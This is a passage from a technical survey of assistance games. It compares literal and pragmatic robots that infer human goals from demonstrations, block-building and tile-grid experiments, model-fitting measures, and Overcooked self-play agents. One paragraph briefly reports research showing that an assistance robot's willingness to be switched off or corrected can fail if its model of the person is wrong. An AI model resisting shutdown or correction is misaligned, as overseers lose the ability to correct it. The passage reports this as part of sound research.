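Now the robot makes a delivery of its own. It scores 1 if it treats the grass as she wants and 0 if it doesn't. It can also stop and ask her, which scores 0.75. After seeing her keep to the pavement, the literal robot asks, because acting on its best guess would score only 2/3 on average. The pragmatic robot keeps to the pavement without asking. If she crossed the grass, both robots cross it too.

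| Human | Robot | Score if she wants it off the grass | Score if she doesn't mind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.8125 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The last pair, a literal human and a pragmatic robot, does worst because a human who doesn't mind the grass still takes the pavement half the time, at random, and the robot wrongly concludes that the grass is forbidden.

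### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in this order, allowing for ties, in any game with a shared payoff. Write $H_0$ for the literal human and $R_0$ for the robot that best-responds to her. Write $H_1$ for the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ for the robot that best-responds to $H_1$. If $U$ is the expected payoff, the ranking amounts to three inequalities, and each takes one line to prove:

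1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because $R_1$ is a best response to $H_1$.
2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because $H_1$ improves on $H_0$ when the partner is $R_0$.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because $R_0$ is a best response to $H_0$.

The proof requires much more of the robots than of the person. Each robot must be the best possible partner for the human it assumes, while the teacher can be clumsy as long as she does no worse than if she had not tried to teach. Even this weak condition can fail. If her hints follow a code that the literal robot reads backwards, like the reversed lantern code, teaching makes things worse and the second line no longer holds. The first line fails if real teachers behave differently from $H_1$, because $R_1$ is then a best response to $H_1$ rather than to them.

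The ranking favours the literal robot for a designer who worries about the worst case. With these two kinds of people, the literal robot's worst result is $U(H_0,R_0)$ and the pragmatic robot's is $U(H_0,R_1)$, which cannot be higher. But wrongly expecting a teacher can still lower the score less than wrongly expecting a literal human. In the park, the first mistake lowers it by 0.0625 and the second by 0.125. If a share $p$ of people teach, the literal robot averages $0.8125 + 0.0625p$ and the pragmatic robot averages $0.75 + 0.25p$, so the pragmatic robot does better on average when more than a third of people teach. A designer who cares about the average therefore needs to know what share of people teach, and whether they do it in the way the robot expects.

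### Fifty-eight people and three colours of tile

Milli and Dragan took their recordings from an earlier psychology study, *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which recruited 60 people online to steer a marker across a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow tile earned points and ended the round. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous one lost the player 2 points. This gave $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions, and everyone practised with all eight.

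The experimenters then split the participants into two groups and told both which colours were safe in each round. One group played only for points, worth 2 cents each. The other group also earned points, but knew that another person would watch their moves and apply the lessons to a new grid, and that this person's winnings would be added to the demonstrator's bonus. The experimenters excluded two people for missing data, which left 29 in each group. Each participant played one round with every reward function, for a total of 464 demonstrations.

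People who played for themselves took efficient routes. The teachers wandered in informative ways, passing through several safe colours, staying on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and going back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, against 0.10 for the others. The two groups still won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles did not lower the score. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when teaching requires little more than extra time.

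Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to a standard algorithm for inferring rewards, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It learned the rewards better from the teachers' demonstrations, in line with the second inequality.

Human learners benefited too. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed the recordings to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to show them the colours raised the odds by a further factor of 1.14, with no sign that this effect depended on whether the demonstrator was actually teaching. Wrongly expecting a lesson did not noticeably hurt participants, but the effect of the instruction was so small that a modest harm could easily have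 gone unnoticed.

### The literal robot with real teachers

For their robots, Milli and Dragan used the models of behaviour from the 2018 study. The literal human is Boltzmann-rational. The pedagogic human is also noisy, but she maximises a modified reward that pays her for informing the literal robot:

$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,(b_{t+1} - b_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward for her move at step $t$, $b_t$ is the literal robot's belief in the true reward function just before that move, and $\kappa$ sets how much she cares about teaching. This explains the back-and-forth movements. A second trip over an orange tile earns no points, but it is further evidence that orange is safe.

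The robots start by giving each of the eight reward functions a probability of 1/8, update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each move, and finally guess the most likely function. Milli and Dragan measured how often the guess was right. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The robots interpreted recordings that people had made for themselves or for another person, and the people never interacted with the robots.

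When Milli and Dragan generated demonstrations from their two models of human behaviour, the pragmatic robot did better with teachers than the literal robot did, as predicted. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) similarly reports that, with artificial teachers, a pragmatic learner with a pedagogic teacher reached perfect performance twice as fast as a literal learner with a teacher who made no effort to be clear. But when Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from real people, the literal robot did better with teachers than the pragmatic robot did.

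| Human | Robot | Predicted place | Place with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 1 | 2 |
| Teaching | Literal | 2 | 1 |
| Not teaching | Literal | 3 | 3 |
| Not teaching | Pragmatic | 4 | 4 |

One prediction clearly held. The pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also more accurate than the pragmatic robot when both learned from people who were teaching. By the first line of the proof, this could not have happened if the pragmatic robot had been a best response to these people.

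The literal robot's lead with teachers was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that it learns better from them. But the experiment does call into question the pragmatic robot's clear advantage in simulation. Milli and Dragan read the ranking as a reason to make robots literal whether or not the person is teaching. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 29 teachers who worked on one small grid and thought they were teaching a human. Accuracy is also not the only consideration. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to people's cues, and so give them more control over the outcome, however accurate the human model is.

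### Teachers who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan first guessed that some of the teachers weren't really teaching, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who played for themselves, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those told to teach. Some people had perhaps ignored the instruction to teach, or tried to follow it in a way that the model didn't capture.

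To see how much this could matter, they simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70 per cent of the time and were otherwise literal. The pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed, which makes sense because in theory its results with literal and pedagogic teachers both fall between the pragmatic robot's best and worst results.

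People might also switch between teaching and playing within a single round. Milli and Dragan modelled this as a mixture,

$$H_M(a \mid s, r) = \alpha\,H_P(a \mid s, r) + (1-\alpha)\,H_L(a \mid s, r),$$

in which each action comes from the pedagogic model $H_P$ with probability $\alpha$ and from the literal model $H_L$ otherwise. The best single value for all the teachers was $\alpha = 0.5$. With simulated teachers who all behaved this way, the pragmatic robot still got 97 per cent right. But the values that best fitted individual teachers were spread out and tended to fall into two clusters. When the simulation gave each teacher their own value, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent again. An average that describes the group well had hidden the differences that caused most of the errors.

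Mixtures with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.99$ also fitted the teachers far better than either pure model did, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to a few of the moves people made. Suppose the pedagogic model gives some move a probability of one in a million, while the literal model gives it one in two. Mixing in 1 per cent of the literal model raises the probability to about 0.005, or 5,000 times as high. A few such moves can dominate a person's score, so a much better fit need not mean that the mixture describes how people teach.

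Neither mixture fully explains the result. In simulation, the pragmatic robot still did better than the literal one after losing ten points, but with real teachers it did worse. Milli and Dragan infer that people also depart from the pedagogic model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal robot handles these departures better too.

Ho and colleagues had already found one departure from the model in a different experiment, where people showed a partner which of three places on a grid held the reward. For one of these places, the model predicted no difference between teachers and people who simply walked there. But the teachers swerved on the way in an average of 0.83 out of three trials, against 0.26 for the others. They may have wanted to make it obvious that they were now heading straight for the goal. A pragmatic robot that isn't designed to recognize this signal could take the swerve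 for a hint about something else.

The parameters may also be partly responsible. Ho and colleagues had chosen them so that the simulated paths looked comparable to human ones. That is a reasonable way to study teaching, but it is a loose standard for a robot that draws strong conclusions from small details.

A robot doesn't have to decide in advance whether its user is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) analysed the same demonstrations with a model observer that was unsure whether the demonstrator was teaching, and that estimated the rewards and the demonstrator's intention together. It learned more from the teachers' demonstrations and judged them more likely to be intentional lessons. Unlike the mixture with a single $\alpha$, which treats every move as a fresh draw, an observer that considers a whole demonstration can use early signs of teaching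 to interpret later moves. It still relies on a model of what teaching looks like, so an unfamiliar way of teaching could mislead it too.

### Predicting actions and inferring goals

The obvious repair is to give the pragmatic robot a human model that fits people better. Milli and Dragan tried this with the action mixture, and the robot did no better than before. They explain how this can happen by separating two measures of a model's quality. Suppose a record contains goals $\theta_i$ and the actions $x_i$ that people with those goals took. The *predictive likelihood* of a model $m$ is the probability it gives to the actions when the goals are known, and its *inferential likelihood* is the probability it gives to the goals when the actions are known:

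$$\mathcal{L}_X(m) = \prod_i m(x_i \mid \theta_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\Theta(m) = \prod_i b_m(\theta_i \mid x_i),$$

where $b_m(\theta \mid x)$ is the belief in goal $\theta$ that a robot using the model reaches by Bayes' rule after seeing action $x$. A robot that has to work out what someone wants needs the second measure to be high. Milli and Dragan give an example with two goals, three actions and nine observations to show that the two measures can disagree.

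| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A: times observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal A: both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B: times observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Goal B: first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B: second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model predicts the actions better. It assigns probability 2/3 to six of the nine observations and 1/3 to the other three, so its predictive likelihood is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3 \approx 0.0033$. The second model assigns 2/3 to four observations and 1/3 to five, so its likelihood is $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5 \approx 0.0008$, a quarter as large.

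Both models correctly treat action 1 as proof of goal A and action 3 as proof of goal B, so their inferences differ only for action 2, which occurs three times. The robot starts with even odds. Under the first model, action 2 is equally likely for both goals, so the robot stays at 1/2 each time, and the inferential likelihood is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Under the second model, the robot assigns probability 2/3 to B after seeing action 2. B is the true goal in two of the three cases, so the inferential likelihood is $(2/3)^2(1/3) \approx 0.148$. The second model is therefore better for inferring goals, even though it predicts actions worse. (The paper prints a cube in place of the square, which would reverse the comparison, but only three observations are ambiguous.)

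The first model's probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. It does worse because the robot starts with even odds on the two goals, although goal B occurs six times in the record and goal A only three. The second model overstates how often people who want B take action 2, which happens to make up for the robot's underestimate of how common B is. If the robot started with the correct odds of two to one in favor of B, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128, so the better predictor would again do better.

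The two measures can also disagree when the starting odds are right, provided both models are imperfect. In the park example, 90 per cent of people might enter by the left gate whatever their goal, while their route matches their goal 80 per cent of the time. One model includes the gate preference but treats the route as random. The other includes the link between route and goal but treats the gate as random. The geometric average of the probability assigned to each person's behaviour, taken over many people, is about 36 per cent for the first model and 30 per cent for the second. The first predicts better, but a robot using it will never learn anything about the grass, whereas a robot using the second can guess a person's goal correctly four times out of five after a single trip.

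So a designer who compares human models by how well they predict actions may choose one that captures people's habits but misses what their actions signal about their goals. Cross-entropy, which Laidlaw and colleagues use to score human models in Minecraft, measures this kind of predictive accuracy. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models to inferential likelihood instead, but note that this is harder because Bayes' rule divides by a sum over every possible goal. It also requires records of people whose goals are already known. Ho and colleagues had such records because they had assigned the reward functions themselves.

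Predictive accuracy still has some value. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much an error in the human model can distort the inferred reward. It proves that, when actions are continuous, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. However, the proof constructs this case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

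Their good news is a bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the human model. Then, on average over records,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence on the right is the model's cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy any model could reach, given how random the person's behavior is. Better prediction therefore lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward.

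The bound requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with $c$ measuring how strongly. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make that choice more likely. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. In their experiments with gridworlds and a lunar landing game, including one with human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

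A smaller upper bound on the error does not guarantee a smaller error, so the result is compatible with the example of the nine observations. The bound does not apply if a designer picks the model that covers only the gates, because that model predicts the same behaviour whatever the person wants, and so no positive $c$ satisfies the condition.

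## A block-building game and the case for reading actions as signals

Milli and Dragan took their results as a reason to build literal robots. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac favored pragmatic ones, arguing that a literal robot can become impossible to correct. In their example game, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks, two of which are already in place. The person adds the third block, and the robot sees where she put it and adds the fourth. Each block can go at the side or on top. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The pair gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

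| Her block | Robot's block | Score if she wants A | Score if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

### The most that a literal robot can learn

Let $b$ be the robot's initial belief that she wants A. A literal human who wants A always puts her block at the side. If she wants B, both positions are equally good, so she picks one at random. When a literal robot sees her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives it a new belief in A of

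$$b' = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The formula already assumes a person who never makes mistakes, so she cannot raise the robot's belief further by being more careful. Starting from even odds, the robot's belief in her actual goal rises to 2/3, as it did in the park, where the pavement also suited both of the woman's possible goals. More generally, if $k$ actions are best for her actual goal and $m$ are best for another goal, an action that is best for both multiplies the odds of her actual goal over the other by only $m/k$, which is 2 in the block game.

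The robot now places its own block. Putting it at the side earns $2b'$ on average and putting it on top earns $2(1-b')$, so the robot should choose the side only if $b'$ is above one half, which requires $b$ to be above one third. If $b$ is lower, the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B.

She can't prevent this by starting on top. A literal human who wants A would never do that, so the robot becomes certain that she wants B and completes B by putting its block at the side. So if the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the pair builds B whatever she does. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on the same result, describes the ceiling as a bound that holds "no matter how rational the human is".

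### Four levels of reasoning

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up their models in four steps. They start with a literal human, then add a literal robot that responds with some random error. The third model is a pedagogic human who chooses the move that will score best with that robot, and the fourth is a pragmatic robot that expects her to choose this way.

The literal robot's random error is essential. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and the literal robot is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. If she starts at the side, the robot gives A a probability of 18 per cent and usually puts its block on top. If she starts on top, it gives B a probability of 100 per cent, so when she wants B it chooses correctly more often than if she had started at the side.

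| Her block | Chance that the literal robot then chooses the side | Her expected score if she wants A | Her expected score if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 22% | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| Top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If she wants A, she should start at the side, because a slip by the robot would then save her shape, whereas after a block on top it would make things worse. If she wants B, a slip can only hurt her, so she should start on top, where the robot slips less. Her best first move now depends on the shape she wants, which removes the tie that held back the literal robot. A pragmatic robot that expects this pattern takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B, and the pair scores 2 for either shape, however unlikely the robot thought A at the start.

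With a literal robot that never slips, the pedagogic human would have no reason to prefer either move. Below one third, she would score 0 if she wanted A and 2 if she wanted B, wherever she started. If the robot slips only rarely, she has a tiny preference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a sufficiently rational person will act on even this preference, though the rationality required can grow exponentially as the robot becomes more reliable.

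Even in the example above, the pragmatic robot has to assume that the person is very reliable. After seeing a block placed at the side, its belief in A passes one half only if it assumes that the person's $\beta$ is above about 10.5. Someone with that $\beta$, choosing between two options that differ by 1 point, would pick the worse one about once in 36,000 decisions. If the literal robot's $\beta$ is 5 instead of 1, the person's $\beta$ has to be about 650. A pragmatic robot that allowed for ordinary human carelessness would therefore put its block on top, as the literal robot does. The paper's main theorem avoids this difficulty by taking the limit in which people are perfectly rational.

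### Where the code comes from

The pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot arrive at the same code because both start from the literal human, who acts without trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call the code a focal point. On their account, the literal human's behaviour gives each move a default meaning, and both players can reason from that meaning without having to agree on anything.

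This answers a question that Fisac and colleagues left open in 2017. They imagined a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue seems natural, but the reverse works equally well if both players expect it. They predicted that robots would need to account for how people settle on focal points, and left the method to later research.

Reasoning up from a literal human does select a code in the two-round kitchen. Suppose a literal human acts as though the robot already knew the dish. A literal robot can then infer which dish she wants from a tomato or a wait, but not from bread, which can start either dish. A pedagogic human therefore avoids bread, and the pragmatic robot learns to expect code 1, in which a tomato means soup and a wait means a sandwich.

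However, the method can only find signals that already matter for the task, so it fails on the buttons. Pressing a button achieves nothing by itself, so a literal human presses one at random regardless of what she wants. The literal robot learns nothing from this, the pedagogic human has no reason to prefer either button, and the pragmatic robot learns nothing either. The same is true of the sexton's lanterns. People would probably match the colours, but because of what colours mean to them, which isn't part of the payoffs.

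The term "focal point" also overstates how much there is to select in the block game. Only one pair of policies scores 2 for both shapes, because a block on top always spoils A. The four steps are useful for finding this single best equilibrium, but they do not choose between equally good ones.

In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to select conventions for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. They started from a player that acts at random and trained each further level to play well with the level below. In principle, the random starting player determines the result. But when they trained the levels one after another, the levels picked up arbitrary codes, and the fifth scored 22.8 out of 25 with its training partner but only 17.0 with equivalent partners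 from other training runs. Training all the levels at the same time almost removed the difference, with scores of 23.5 and 23.2.

Even a stable hierarchy can miss conventions that people have taught each other. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares human Hanabi players with five levels of agents, the lowest of which takes hints literally. The players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. One of these is to give a hint about one card so that the partner plays a different one. Based on the literal content of the hints, about 70 per cent of such plays should have failed, but only 6 per cent did. No level of agent came close to using hints about other cards this well, and the fifth level seldom tried.

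### When one round of reasoning is enough

The main theorem of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac covers a class of games that they call action-separable. A game belongs to this class if it meets two conditions, both judged in the limit where the person and the robot are perfectly rational:

- Every goal has its own signal. The moves that are best for a pedagogic human with one goal must not include any move that is best for her with another goal.
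- Signalling costs nothing. After any of these moves, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known her goal from the start.

In such a game, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot play an optimal equilibrium of the whole game, however long it lasts. The human's first move reveals her goal, so from then on the robot acts as if it had always known the goal. Her first move also sacrifices no reward, so the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair would. No pair can earn more than that, so the two policies are optimal and therefore in equilibrium.

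Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also give an algorithm that tests whether a game qualifies and, if it does, returns the code. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves open to each player, so it needs about as much as planning for a robot that knows the goal. It needs much less than Malik and colleagues' method, which considers robot plans for the whole game.

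The conditions exclude some of the games described earlier. The paperclip game breaks the second condition because the person gives up 0.02 to show that she is nearly indifferent. The button game breaks the first. In both cases the algorithm reports that the game does not qualify. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which a move only partly identifies the goal to future work.

### The cost when people do not signal

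The theorem assumes that the person signals, but the payoff table also shows what happens if she doesn't. Suppose again that $b$ is below one third and matches how often people really want A.

With a literal robot, everyone who wants B gets it and nobody who wants A does, so the average score is $2(1-b) = 2-2b$ whether people are literal or pedagogic. With a pragmatic robot, pedagogic people always score 2. Literal people who want A also score 2, because they start at the side. But literal people who want B start at the side half the time, and the robot then completes the wrong shape, so they average 1. The average for all literal people is therefore $2b + (1-b) = 1+b$.

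If a share $q$ of people are pedagogic, the pragmatic robot does better on average when

$$2q + (1+b)(1-q) > 2-2b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

| Initial belief in A | Literal robot's average | Pragmatic robot's average with literal people | Share of pedagogic people needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 50% |
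| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 14% |

When the probability of A is above one third, the literal robot also puts its block at the side whatever she does, so the two robots act alike. They act differently only when A is fairly unlikely, and the less likely A is, the more often people have to signal for the pragmatic robot to do better than the literal one.

A robot could also take the share $q$ of pedagogic people into account. If it knows $q$, it expects someone who wants B to start at the side with probability $(1-q)/2$, so by Bayes' rule it responds with a block at the side exactly when $q$ is above the break-even share. On average it does at least as well as either of the other robots. But someone has to estimate $q$, and if the estimate is below the break-even share, people who want A are stuck again.

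### Responsiveness and average score

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac claim that pragmatic robots are more responsive. In the block game, this is true of the outcome but not of the robot's behaviour. When $b$ is below one third, the literal robot responds to each of the person's moves by doing the opposite, so it always completes B. The pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whatever she does, which leaves the choice of shape to her. A robot with no model of people could also always put its block at the side.

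The pragmatic robot still gives people useful control over the outcome, because anyone who knows what it will do can get either shape. With the literal robot, even an experienced user can't get shape A. Users don't need to think of their move as a signal, only to notice that the pragmatic robot always puts its block at the side. Someone who uses it every day might learn this quickly, and the share of people who "signal" would then rise with experience.

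The two robots also fail different people. If $b = 0.1$ and nobody signals, the literal robot always fails the 10 per cent of people who want A. The pragmatic robot never fails them but fails half of those who want B, which is 45 per cent of everyone. If failing someone who wants A were more than 4.5 times as bad as failing someone who wants B, the pragmatic robot would be the better choice even though nobody signals. But a literal robot whose rewards reflected that difference would switch to the side at the same ratio.

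The case for the pragmatic robot is stronger when the robot's initial belief is wrong. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 10 per cent, but 40 per cent of people want A. The literal robot then averages 1.2. The pragmatic robot averages 1.4 even if nobody signals, because its choice of position does not depend on the initial belief. The choice between the two robots therefore depends on whether the designer worries more about being wrong about what people want or about how they behave.

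Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot "corrigible" because a single action by the person can change its estimate of her goal. Researchers often use the word differently, to describe an AI system that lets people switch it off or correct it. That property also depends on the robot's model. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an assistance robot is corrigible in a simple off-switch game. It also cites an objection by Carey and colleagues that this can fail if the robot's model is wrong.

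### Do people signal?

The paper's validation does not show how many people signal, because it had no human participants. It consists of calculations of the robot's beliefs in the block game for different starting beliefs and levels of rationality. In the tile game, the pedagogic model was the better fit for 70 per cent of the people told to teach. That was a different task, but the figure is below the 78 per cent that the robot needs.

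People seem to signal a little without being told to. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of people play an assistance game with coloured blocks. One player had one of 48 possible secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to a particular room, and the other could move a block or pass. When the first player opened with a useful move, it tended to rule out more of the other goals than a randomly chosen useful move would have. This may not all be teaching, since someone who simply begins with the blocks that are free to move could produce a similar pattern. The helpers passed on more than 40 per cent of their first turns and became more active as the game went on, so they did not treat one move as decisive.

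Signalling is much easier to rely on when people know they are communicating. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) asked 30 people to convey a text pattern to a program by giving example strings that fit it. When they could give only fitting examples, people succeeded 95 per cent of the time with a pragmatic program and 51 per cent with a literal one.

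The explanation of how the pragmatic program works has the same structure as the block game. One cartoon face wears glasses and another wears glasses and a hat. "Glasses" is true of both, but a speaker who meant the second face could have said "hat", so "glasses" probably means the first. In the same way, a block at the side fits both shapes, but someone who wanted B could have used the top, so a block at the side probably means the other shape.

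*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020) reports an earlier experiment in which 48 people needed an average of 2.8 fewer symbols to convey a picture to a pragmatic program than to a literal one, and 77 per cent of them found the pragmatic program easier. The participants had been told that they were communicating, and they saw the program's latest guess after every symbol. Their symbols had no purpose except to inform the program, whereas someone building a shape has other reasons for putting a block where she does.

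A robot can sometimes get past the ceiling without any signalling. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, designed a robot that steers towards situations in which people with different goals would act differently next. It plans several moves ahead and weighs what it would learn against progress on the task. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. It still needs a human model, consisting of a set of plausible ways to pursue each goal, but it doesn't need people to teach.

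In the block game, a simple solution of this kind is to let the robot go first. If it puts its block at the side, a person who wants A has to add hers at the side and a person who wants B has to add hers on top. Even a literal human then scores 2 every time.

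## Overcooked: assistants trained with copies of themselves meet people

In the block game, the robot had to find out what the person wanted. An assistant that already knows what she wants can still fail her, because it also has to predict what she will do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this second problem on its own in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can. Both cooks know the reward, so the agent doesn't have to infer a goal and only has to coordinate.

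Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, had worked so well in games such as Go because those games were competitive. Programs trained this way had already beaten experts, which made it tempting to train assistants the same way.

### What self-play guarantees

They illustrate the difference with two small games. In both, the agent goes left or right, and then the person does. In the competitive game, the person wants the agent's score to be as low as possible. The agent goes right, because a perfect opponent would then go left and leave it with 3 points. If she goes right by mistake, it gets 7. In the cooperative game, she shares the agent's score. The agent goes left, because a perfect partner would then bring the score to 8. If she makes a mistake, they get 1, the lowest score in the game.

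The same thing happens in larger games. Let $V(\pi, \sigma)$ be the agent's expected score when it follows policy $\pi$ and the other player follows $\sigma$, and suppose that self-play has found a perfect pair, $(\pi^*, \sigma^*)$. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, $\sigma^*$ is the reply that hurts the agent most, so any other reply leaves the agent at least as well off:

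$$V(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge V(\pi^*, \sigma^*) \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

When the players share a score, $\sigma^*$ is the reply that helps most, and the inequality turns round:

$$V(\pi^*, \sigma) \le V(\pi^*, \sigma^*) \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

The agent's self-play score is therefore the least it can get against other opponents in a competitive game, but the most it can get with other partners in a cooperative one. An agent that perfectly plays its half of the best pair of strategies can still get the lowest possible score if its partner plays differently.

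Competition also makes training more varied, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. An opponent keeps finding weaknesses to exploit, so the program keeps meeting new situations. Once two cooperating copies have settled on a workable routine, nothing pushes them to try another.

### The kitchen and the cooks

The cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. A game lasts 400 steps.

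Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring, they travel round a loop and collide if they go in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a central counter, and passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them round.

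They trained a separate agent for each kitchen, using several methods. One agent learned by self-play. Another came from population-based training, in which three agents played with one another and an altered copy of the best regularly replaced the worst. A third was a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and replanned after seeing what its partner did.

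The alternative was to train an agent with a model of a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games per kitchen, then trained a small neural network to predict a person's next action from the state of the kitchen, a method called behaviour cloning. They treated this model as a fixed part of the environment and trained an agent to score well alongside it. In most kitchens the agent had to start with self-play, because otherwise it learned to let the model do all the work.

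Carroll and colleagues trained the clone on half of the recordings and used the other half to train a second clone for testing. Both clones learned from fairly capable pairs, because the researchers had discarded games that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone.

### Results with a cloned human and with real people

The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves. They did much worse with the second clone and struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with the first clone did much better with that same partner. Human mistakes don't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained directly with the second clone, mistakes included, scored far higher than the self-play agent.

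Carroll and colleagues could run the planners in only two kitchens. The joint planner expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible, and its score fell sharply when the partner was slower. A planner that knew exactly how the second clone would behave did much better. But a planner that used the first clone to predict the second often got stuck in a loop with it and scored little or nothing, although both clones had learned from the same pool of games. Every agent in these tests always chose its most likely action, so no random move could break the loop.

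In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of its rivals in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent ($p = 0.01$). This analysis left out 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent falls just short of significance ($p = 0.06$), while its lead over the population agent remains significant.

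The self-play agents failed when people didn't play the way the agents' training partners had. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents had learned to use only the top pot, but people used both. An agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while she was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, an agent acted as if traffic went only one way round, and kept colliding with a person coming the other way until she changed direction. The agent trained with a clone usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup.

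The self-play agents were also confidently wrong when used to predict people's actions. They sometimes assigned so little probability to what a person did that Carroll and colleagues had to raise it to one in a thousand before they could calculate an average error.

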